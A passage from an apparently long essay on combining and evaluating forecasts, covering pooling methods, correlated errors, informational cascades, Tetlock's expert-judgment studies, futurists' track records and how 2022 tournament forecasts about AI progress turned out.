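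A more practical problem is that if everyone deferred, nobody would find anything new. Lewis's solution is to keep two numbers: the probability by one's own lights, and the probability all things considered, which takes account of other people's views. A researcher could think an upheaval is 80% likely by her own lights, spend years developing that case, and still bet as if it were 50%. Her colleagues need to know the 80% so that they don't count other people's views more than once when they combine forecasts. Suppose Adam's own view is 80%, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%, for an average of 53%. If Beatrice moves to 60% after hearing Adam and reports only that, the average of the reported numbers is 60%, because Adam's view has been counted one and a half times.

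### Two ways to combine forecasts

Averaging the probabilities, as Lewis does, is called linear pooling. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds and then converts the result back into a probability. For two forecasts p and q with equal weight, the pooled odds are

√[ p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q) ].

The chance of an upheaval by 2035 is 80% on the fast view and 2% on the slow view. The linear pool is the 41% given earlier. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 49, so the logarithmic pool has odds of √(4/49), or 2 to 7, which is 22%. The logarithmic pool is lower because 1 to 49 is much further from even odds than 4 to 1 is.

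If exactly one of the two views is right, and each is equally likely to be, the correct probability is 41%. Logarithmic pooling makes more sense if the two numbers are noisy readings of the same evidence, with errors about as likely to raise the log odds as to lower them. The two methods also respond differently to news, such as an event that doubles everyone's odds because it is twice as likely if an upheaval is coming as if one isn't.

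| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 41% | 22% |
| Pool first, then update | 58% | 36% |
| Update each forecast, then pool | 46% | 36% |

Whether the staff pool the views before or after updating on the news makes no difference with logarithmic pooling, but it does with linear pooling at fixed weights, because the news is also evidence about which view is right and fixed weights ignore that. If the staff update the weights as well, linear pooling gives 58% in either order.

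Logarithmic pooling has its own problems. If one person says 0%, the pooled probability is 0% whatever the others think. When a question has three or more possible answers, the pooled probability of one answer can depend on how the group divides up the rest.

Neither method can give a result outside the range of the forecasts, and sometimes the right answer lies outside it. Suppose two people start at 50%, each finds a different piece of evidence, and each moves to 70%. Together, the two pieces of evidence support odds of 7/3 × 7/3, a probability of about 84%, but both methods give 70%. If they had both found the same piece of evidence, 70% would be right. In forecasting tournaments, pooling has improved accuracy, and then pushing the result towards 0% or 100% has improved it further, but how far to push depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which their forecasts alone don't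 show.

### What averaging can't remove

For numerical estimates such as dates, an exact identity shows how much averaging helps. If c is the average of n guesses x₁ to xₙ and t is the truth, then

(c − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − c)².

The squared error of a crowd's average guess equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. This follows because each person's error is the crowd's error plus the difference between her guess and the crowd's average. Squaring and averaging these errors eliminates the cross term, since differences from an average add up to zero.

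Suppose three people guess that a milestone will arrive in 2030, 2035 and 2055, and it arrives in 2032. Their average guess is 2040, which is 8 years off, so the crowd's squared error is 64. The individual squared errors are 4, 9 and 529, which average 180.7. The crowd's squared error equals this average minus the variance of the guesses (180.7 − 116.7 = 64).

The crowd can therefore never do worse than its average member on this measure. It can easily do worse than its best members, and here two of the three people were closer than the crowd. Adding wild guesses does not necessarily help, because they raise the average individual error as well as the spread. The identity also applies to the Brier score when a group averages its probabilities.

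A wide spread of guesses can't reveal an error that everyone shares. If all three people had guessed ten years later, the spread would still be 116.7, but the crowd's squared error would be 324. They could discover that their guesses were all too late only by learning the true answer or hearing from an outsider with different information.

Shared errors also limit what a group gains by growing. Lewis compares people to cheap thermometers: with independent errors, the average of 100 readings is about ten times as accurate as one. But suppose every pair of people has errors with a correlation of ρ. If each person's error has variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, so n people are worth only

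n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. Twenty colleagues with ρ = 0.5 count as about 1.9. Hiring a thousand more would not bring the total above 2, because half of the variance in each person's error comes from something they all share, and averaging leaves it untouched. Five people with ρ = 0.1 count as about 3.6, so a small mixed group can be worth more than a large uniform one if its members are individually about as accurate.

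The formula is about correlated errors, not correlated opinions. People may agree because they are all correct. An institute can estimate ρ only from questions that have resolved, and ρ may be higher for questions about 2045 than for questions about next year. The 0.5 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the figure for long-range forecasts at an institute.

People who learn from the same teachers can end up sharing the same errors. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard, who had heard the arguments from different teachers, mostly rejected it. Kelly doesn't think students are foolish to follow good teachers, who may judge better than they do. But he argues that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence",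 because a student who adopts her teacher's belief adds no further evidence.

### Agreement among people hired for a view

The earlier example of six researchers showed that agreement among people hired for holding a view is no evidence for it. Most hiring selects less strictly for people's views. Suppose 60% of the people who have studied AI closely would hold the fast view if it were true, and 30% would hold it if it were false. If ten of them, picked at random, all hold it, the likelihood ratio is 2 to the tenth power, or about 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

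Suppose that people who hold the fast view are four times as likely to get a job at the institute as people who don't. Then about 86% of its staff will hold the view if it's true and about 63% if it's false. If ten staff all hold the view, their agreement is evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of about 21 to 1. That is still useful evidence, but anyone who treated the ten as a random sample would overstate the ratio by a factor of nearly fifty. The institute probably doesn't know how strongly its hiring selects for the view.

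Changes of mind after hiring can be more informative. If four of the ten later give up the fast view, the institute didn't hire them for that change. But people who change their minds may leave, and an institute that counts only its current staff would miss those who do.

### How discussion can hide evidence

Even a well-chosen group can lose information because of the order in which people speak. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described what they called an informational cascade, in which sensible people ignore their own evidence. Suppose staff at a meeting take turns saying whether they favour the fast or the slow view. The two views start out equally likely, and each person has private evidence that points to the right one 70% of the time.

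1. The first speaker says "fast", because her evidence points that way.
2. The second speaker's evidence also points to fast, so he agrees. If it had pointed to slow, the two pieces would have cancelled out, and we can assume that he would have gone with his own.
3. The third speaker's evidence points to slow. But she can infer that two pieces point to fast, so on balance fast is 70% likely, and she says "fast".
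4. The fourth speaker learns nothing from the third, who would have said "fast" whatever her evidence was. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

Even if twenty people now agree, their agreement carries only as much information as the first two speakers' evidence, which gives odds of about 5.4 to 1. A group like this settles on the wrong view about 16% of the time, whatever its size. If 21 people each wrote down which way their own evidence pointed and then counted the votes, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

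Cascades are fragile because so little evidence supports them. A newcomer whose own evidence favoured the slow view by 9 to 1 would disagree openly, and the next speaker would have good reason to listen. In this example, stating probabilities would also prevent the cascade. The third speaker would say 70%, rather than the 93% she would have given if her evidence had pointed to fast, so the others could work out which way her evidence pointed.

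Partial deference also does damage. A reader's comment on a forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations in which people take turns guessing a cow's weight, and each guess is a weighted average of the crowd's guess so far and the person's own observation. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the truth. The arithmetic supports this. If each person after the first gives the crowd half the weight, the first person's observation still makes up about a quarter of the average after twenty guesses, when it should make up a twentieth.

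### When more communication makes a group less reliable

Premature agreement can also stop a group from collecting the evidence that would correct it. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. In each round they use the method they currently think is better, then update on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If early bad luck convinces everyone that the new method is worse, they all use the old one and learn nothing more about the new one. In Zollman's simulations, groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist heard from only two others, found the better method more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but they took longer.

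A simpler version shows why. Three researchers know that the old method works half the time. The new one works 60% of the time, but they think it might work only 40% of the time, and they start with odds of 1.2 to 1 that it is the better method. Each tries the new method once per round. Every success multiplies the odds by 1.5, every failure divides them by 1.5, and a researcher gives up on the method when the odds fall below even. If they share every result, there is about a 54% chance that all three eventually abandon the better method for good. If they work separately, each researcher's chance of giving up rises to two-thirds, but the chance that all three give up is only about 30%. Otherwise, at least one continues and collects enough evidence to convince the others when they finally share their results.

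In a 2010 paper, Zollman used the history of stomach ulcers to illustrate how scientists can abandon a good idea. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Zollman found that stubborn scientists can also keep a good idea alive, and then full communication does no harm. But if they are stubborn and also hear little from each other, the group can stay divided for too long.

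Later work has weakened the case for limiting communication. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model in 2017 with a much wider range of settings. They found that limiting communication helped only where learning is hard, with few scientists, small experiments and methods that are almost equally good. In other settings, well-connected groups were faster and about as reliable as less connected ones. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed several of the model's assumptions and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on them.

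An institute that studies the future of AI resembles the hard case in having few people and weak evidence. But it fits badly with the key assumption that giving up a view cuts off the evidence for it, because some of that evidence, such as benchmark results and adoption figures, keeps appearing whatever people at the institute believe. Giving up a view does stop the work of turning it into precise predictions. This is a reason to keep someone working on an unpopular view, but only a weak reason to stop colleagues from talking to each other.

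### Writing forecasts down before discussion

The models of cascades and deference support a quick routine. Before a discussion, each person writes down a probability and the main reasons for it without seeing anyone else's. Somebody then shows all the forecasts at once, the group talks, and everyone writes a second forecast. The first forecast is what Lewis calls the probability by one's own lights, and the second is the probability all things considered. If the group wants to pool its forecasts, using the first set avoids counting anyone's opinion twice.

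Discussion still matters, because two people who both say 70% can only find out whether they are relying on the same evidence by comparing reasons. The group should say 70% if they share one piece of evidence and 84% if they have two. If the group keeps the forecasts from before and after the discussion, it can later check whether talking made them more accurate or only more alike, and estimate how strongly its members' errors are correlated.

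But writing forecasts down before discussion can't remove the influences people already have in common. If twenty colleagues were hired for similar views and have read the same essays, their written forecasts may still be about as informative as two independent ones. To do much better, the institute has to collect forecasts from people with different training and sources before telling them what its own staff think.

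## Track records of experts, futurists and forecasting tournaments

An institute that collects forecasts from outsiders has to decide how much to trust them, and past accuracy is the obvious guide. Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts, including government officials, professors and journalists, to forecast political and economic events, some inside their own fields and some outside them. He described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The public radio producer WNYC Studios counts more than 82,000 predictions in the project, while the Long Now Foundation, which hosted a talk by Tetlock, counts 28,000. Each forecast covered three possible outcomes, so WNYC probably counted each outcome separately.

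Experts rated each of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10. An online summary that shares the book's title, *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether economic growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Most questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead.

### Experts, simple rules and statistical models

Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical rules. The crudest gives each of the three outcomes the same probability, like a chimpanzee throwing darts. An expert can know a good deal and still lose to this rule. Suppose she always gives 80% to her favourite outcome and 10% to each of the others, and her favourite happens half the time, well above chance. Her Brier score, averaged over the three outcomes, is about 0.25, worse than the chimpanzee's 0.22. With the same knowledge, she would have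 scored 0.21 if she had given her favourite 50% and the others 25% each.

As a group, Tetlock's experts did slightly better than chance. They struggled to outdo people from other fields who answered the same questions, or a rule that simply predicted past frequencies for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Their accuracy fell as they looked further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, revisit these findings and object that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, interprets the results to mean that experts are bad forecasters but other people are worse.

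The experts' accuracy depended more on how they reasoned than on what they had studied. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big theory and apply it confidently to new cases. Foxes draw on several theories, expect exceptions and make more cautious forecasts. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the book's results, the best foxes' predictions accounted for 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' for less than 7%. The best foxes came close to the accuracy of rules that extrapolated each country's recent trend. Formal statistical models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, did better than all the experts.

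Foxes made better forecasts inside their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs made worse ones, especially on longer-range questions. This is perhaps because somebody who knows a lot can find support for a favourite theory in almost any event. If most of an institute's staff share one theory of how AI will develop, years of study might make them more confident without making them more accurate. But Tetlock only measured thinking styles, using a questionnaire, so something else foxes have in common could explain their better scores.

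The results also depend on which questions he asked. Statistical models need a long series of past figures, so they do best on subjects such as economic growth, where those figures exist and the future usually resembles the past. Nobody has a comparable series for the automation of AI research. Researchers also leave out questions that everybody would get right, such as whether Norway will attack Sweden, which hides some of what experts know. Tetlock and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to define the full set of questions from which to draw a fair sample. They suggest that people who disagree about the value of expertise each nominate hard but fair questions for the other side.

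The experts also worked without help. Cato Unbound, an online magazine that devoted an issue to the book, calls this "hardly the ideal forecasting method". So the study is good evidence about the unaided judgment of individual experts in that period, but it doesn't show how well they could do with training, colleagues or better methods.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked some forecasters to look 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would test a nuclear weapon and officially declare that it had one. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change or a region would secede. Participants spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts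 on a topic if they had worked on it professionally, which made 15 of the 47 participants experts on nuclear proliferation and nine of the 1997 group experts on borders.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Two of these countries were on both lists, so the answer to 5 of the 42 nuclear questions over 25 years was yes. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate rows show the score of someone who used the rate at which such changes actually occurred as the probability for every question. No forecaster could have known that rate in advance.

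| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Experts were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would become nuclear powers. On the 25-year questions, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. Both groups were well calibrated, so nearly all of the experts' advantage was in resolution. The experts also raised fewer false alarms. When they put a country above 50%, they were wrong 15 times out of 66, compared with 37 out of 83 for the generalists.

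Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely reason is that building a nuclear bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has no equally firm principles about when countries break up. They suspect that someone could reproduce most of the experts' nuclear forecasts by answering a few questions: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether allies could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or aid could make it stop. If so, the experts' advantage came mainly from knowing which factors to consider.

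This distinction could help an institute decide where to rely on specialists. The question of how many advanced chips the world can produce by 2030 looks more like the nuclear questions, because the answer depends on factories, machines and power supplies that take years to build. How voters and governments will react to job losses looks more like the border questions, though nobody has tested these comparisons.

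Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, and the average Brier score rose about two and a half times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones. These raw scores exaggerate how much skill the forecasters lost, because more countries changed over longer periods, which made the outcomes less certain and raised everyone's penalties, including those of the base-rate rule. The nuclear experts' penalties were about two-thirds lower than that rule's at 10 years and half as large at 25. On borders, both groups' penalties were about a third lower than the rule's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. These fractions are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places.

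The nuclear result is encouraging but fragile, because it rests on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues test the gap between experts and generalists by treating 126 combinations of country, year of forecast and period as separate observations, and find the gap very unlikely to be due to chance. But a forecaster who expected North Korea to get the bomb was right at both 10 and 25 years because of a single event, so there are fewer than 126 independent observations.

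Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether the experts would have done worse if events had turned out differently. The colleagues they consulted found only one alternative moderately plausible, that Iran would have become a nuclear power by 2022, and it would have slightly increased the experts' lead. They also say that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The study therefore shows that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead with skill, but not how often.

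### Why futurists' records look so different

Old forecasts about technology are closer to what an institute needs, but few came with probabilities. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many are too imprecise to score, while others depend on data that nobody can now find or trust. Even precise forecasts can be hard to grade. One from 1980 was that the world's population would grow by 55% between 1975 and 2000, to 6.35 billion. It reached about 6.1 billion, and graders might disagree about whether that is close enough to count as right.

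Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports an attempt to score such forecasts more systematically. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. He wanted people who had thought seriously about future technology but hadn't become famous for being right. Arb spent about eight weeks on the job and searched 475 files, covering roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction and none of their fiction.

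The table shows the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky leaves ambiguous cases and near misses out of his hit rates, but in the last column they all count as wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Stricter hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

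Karnofsky finds Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation. But he expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Overall, Karnofsky thinks the three did about as well as a thoughtful person might at something they hadn't worked very hard on.

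Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was. Asimov got 48% of his difficult predictions right and Clarke 58%, both slightly better than on their other predictions, while Heinlein got only one of 17 right. If the ratings were accurate, forecasters should generally do worse on difficult predictions. Perhaps graders who know what happened can no longer tell which predictions looked unlikely at the time.

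A much harsher grader started from Wikipedia's list of notable futurists and found that none of those with scorable predictions had got more than 10% right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting ever faster technological progress, got 4 out of 59, or 7%. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited the same predictions to support a claim that Kurzweil was right 86% of the time.

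Karnofsky and the harsher grader mostly looked at different people, which explains part of the gap between their results and means they could both be right. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were famous for their stories, while people often get onto lists of futurists by making startling predictions, which usually fail.

They also followed different rules for vague predictions and near misses. The harsher grader left out statements that could hardly turn out false, such as a claim that something "may well" happen, and counted near misses as wrong. Arb graded some of these vague statements as right. Suppose a futurist makes 100 predictions, of which 30 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong, 20 are near misses and 20 are too vague to be wrong. The futurist's hit rate is 63% if the grader drops the near misses and counts the vague predictions as right, but 38% if the grader drops the vague predictions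 and counts the near misses as wrong.

The way graders' ratings are combined can matter just as much. Volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, on a five-step scale from true to false. About 12% of the ratings were "true", but only three predictions had an average rating that rounds to "true". The volunteers could also skip predictions, so the 12% depends on which ones they chose to rate. Karnofsky counts individual ratings and notes that "false" and "weakly false" outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" by almost three to one. He still places Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", partly because the predictions were so bold. But boldness only excuses the misses if some of the bold predictions came true, and the harsher grader found that Kurzweil's few hits were mostly unexciting, such as widespread use of hearing implants.

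A hit rate also can't show whether a forecaster was overconfident. A later assessment judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's famous 1967 book, *The Year 2000*, to be accurate. If Kahn and Wiener were 90% sure of each one, their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. If they meant something closer to 45%, they were well calibrated. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thinks they were expressing 90% to 95% confidence and were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were often overconfident, but argues that they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true.

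Karnofsky uses these records to defend long-range forecasts about AI. He argues that even if such forecasts are only as reliable as Asimov's, people should still take seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history. This conclusion could hold even if the records were graded strictly, since a 10% chance of something that important would justify preparing for it. However, the futurists' records don't help an institute choose between a fast and a slow view of AI, because the graders didn't compare rival forecasts of the same events.

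Karnofsky also expects today's AI forecasts to be better than the science fiction writers' because people have put far more work into them. That's plausible, but more work doesn't guarantee accuracy. A forecaster can spend months on a detailed model whose result depends mostly on one guessed number. The nuclear experts showed skill over 25 years with about a minute's thought per country, though they drew on years of study.

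### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project could test what makes forecasters more accurate, because it randomly assigned people to different conditions. Comparisons of past forecasters can't easily show such causes. The project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%.

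Tetlock and Mellers gave only some of their volunteers a short training in probability. It covered common biases and taught people to look for base rates and to average several estimates when they had them. Some volunteers worked alone, while others worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons online.

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 8% to 12%, which would take someone from 0.20 to about 0.18. The gain is small, but the training was short, and an institute could easily give it to all its staff. Working in teams helped more. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that teams were on average 23% more accurate than people who worked alone. Forecasters were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that the teams did better because they started with better forecasters.

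After the first year, the project picked the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. Tetlock and colleagues estimated the gain from selecting such people at 25% to 40%, much more than the gain from training. The selection figure is harder to interpret because superforecasters also had unusually good teammates, who may account for some of their later accuracy.

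Luck also affects who finishes in the top 2%, so a good test of skill is whether the same people do well again. Tetlock and Gardner report that forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at about 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have kept it. At that correlation, people who finish well above average one year should keep about two-thirds of their lead the next, if nothing else changes. An institute that picks its best forecasters after one year should therefore expect their lead to shrink somewhat in the second.

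The project's way of combining forecasts also improved them. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a later talk, Tetlock recommended giving more weight to the best forecasters and then extremizing, which means pushing the pooled probability towards 0% or 100%.

As with the two people who both said 70%, extremizing helps only if the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose a group's average forecast is 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. Squaring the odds gives 4 to 1, or 80%. If 80% is the right probability, the change improves the expected Brier score by about 0.018, but if 67% was right, it worsens the score by the same amount.

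The 25-year study suggests that any gain may shrink over long horizons. Tetlock and colleagues compared a plain average with a more complicated method that estimates how much separate information forecasters have. With enough forecasters, the complicated method did best at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average was slightly better at 25. Averaging itself also helped more at 25 years than at shorter horizons. They suggest that specialised knowledge still makes people's forecasts differ at 10 years, but that most of the disagreement at 25 years is noise, which averaging removes.

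### What carries over to decades and rare events

Several kinds of study have linked certain habits to accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues cite research, all on shorter-range questions, in which better forecasters weighed more considerations, updated more sensibly on new evidence and distinguished finer degrees of probability. Most of this evidence is correlational. The training experiment is better evidence that people can learn at least some of these habits, such as starting from a base rate.

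Knowledge of the subject also seems to help if the subject has stable principles. The harsh grader of futurists reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. Steve Yegge, a programmer who knew the software industry from the inside, made nine predictions about it in 2004, most of them only 5 to 10 years ahead, and got about half right. But this example is weak evidence, because the grader chose Yegge after remembering his predictions as accurate.

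Another useful habit is to keep forecasts for different periods consistent. If an event has a constant chance f each year and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century. People often adjust too little for longer periods. In 1997 Tetlock asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The generalists' average was 13% within 10 years and 18% within 25, although a steady risk of 13% per decade would reach 29% in 25 years. The proliferation experts said 5% and 11%, close to the 12% that a steady 5% per decade implies. An institute can check its own staff by asking them about the same risk over two periods, without waiting for any question to resolve. A forecaster whose answers are inconsistent with a steady risk may still have a good reason, such as expecting the risk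 to fall.

Forecasting skill over months may not carry over to decades. Tournament forecasters learn within a year whether they were right and can adjust their methods. They can also revise each forecast as news arrives, which greatly helps those who follow the news closely. A forecast about 2045 has to be useful long before most of the relevant news exists, and the forecaster may have retired before she learns the answer. Short tournaments also provide little evidence about how well people forecast when base rates change. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner saw no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. The later nuclear result is an exception, but Tetlock had picked those questions because their answers change slowly.

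Rare events are even harder to learn from. The IARPA tournament's questions mostly had reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, so success there doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. In the 25-year study, people could only answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Even with a finer scale, it would take a long time to learn which low estimates were more accurate. If one view puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 4%, the probability of 25 years without a catastrophe is 78% on the first view and 36% on the second. Such a period would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 2 to 1.

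Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the experts, who had given lower probabilities, scored better than the generalists. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this follows from the scoring alone, since whoever thinks an event less likely scores better until it happens. For such questions they recommend the log score, which more heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

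The experts' good record also wouldn't have helped anyone forecast the rest of the century. On average, the experts gave a 29% probability of nuclear war within 50 years and the generalists gave 30%, and the two groups were almost as close at 100 years. Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities of war than those who didn't, but their views on deterrence had no correlation with their forecasts of which countries would get the bomb. So even a perfect record on proliferation couldn't have shown who was right about deterrence, the disagreement that mattered most for the long-range risk.

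## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Records of forecasts about politics, war and technology in general are only indirect evidence of how well people forecast AI. By late 2026, some forecasts about AI itself had come due and could be checked directly. Most were made one to four years ahead and concerned things that are easy to count, such as benchmark scores and company revenues.

### The 2022 tournament

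In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

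Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, with an average score that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

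Individual forecasters did no better than two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have done badly on AI benchmarks, where scores rose faster than either group expected. An institute can still easily test its staff's forecasts by scoring both rules on the same questions. If the staff can't beat trend extrapolation, their theories haven't yet improved their short-run forecasts.

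The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress on climate technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Correcting all the forecasts for excessive optimism would have improved the climate forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse.

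### Four surprises about AI

The two groups differed most clearly on four questions about AI. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

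| | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Someone who started out thinking the two groups equally credible would then be 98% sure of the experts.

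But the questions clearly weren't independent, since better language models and training methods helped with all four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities as if they were independent gives the four results together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and it's hard to believe the superforecasters would have bet at those odds against AI progress being fast in general. If the questions amount to one, the fair ratio is the typical one in the table, about 2.8 to 1, which would make our forecaster 74% sure. With correlations of 0.5, the four questions count as about 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio is roughly 5 to 1.

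Even the lower figures are only illustrations, because a group average isn't anybody's view of the future. Suppose a fifth of the experts expected fast progress and gave each of four results a 90% chance, while the rest gave each a 5% chance. The group's average for each result would be 22%, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.2%. But the average of the experts' probabilities for all four results together would be about 13%, because the experts who expected fast progress would have thought the combination likely. Those experts deserve nearly all the credit, and scoring the group as a whole hides this. An institute will learn more by scoring individuals, or views that somebody holds.

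The answers to these four questions were also all surprising in the same way, so they favour whichever group was more optimistic about AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The two groups disagreed sharply about the long-run risk of catastrophe, and the tournament's debates did little to change that. So the organisers checked whether the forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions saw the long-run risks differently. All the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk by 2100 were close to zero.

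Skill and beliefs about risk may be more closely related than the scores suggest, since 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If luck accounts for 70% of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as only about 0.22. But it's also plausible that there is little connection, as with nuclear proliferation and deterrence in Tetlock's 25-year study. Knowing how fast benchmark scores will rise may be of little help in judging whether people can control very capable AI.

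More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave to that outcome. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1, so the more likely outcome will provide little evidence about which group forecasts better.

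### Benchmarks and everything else

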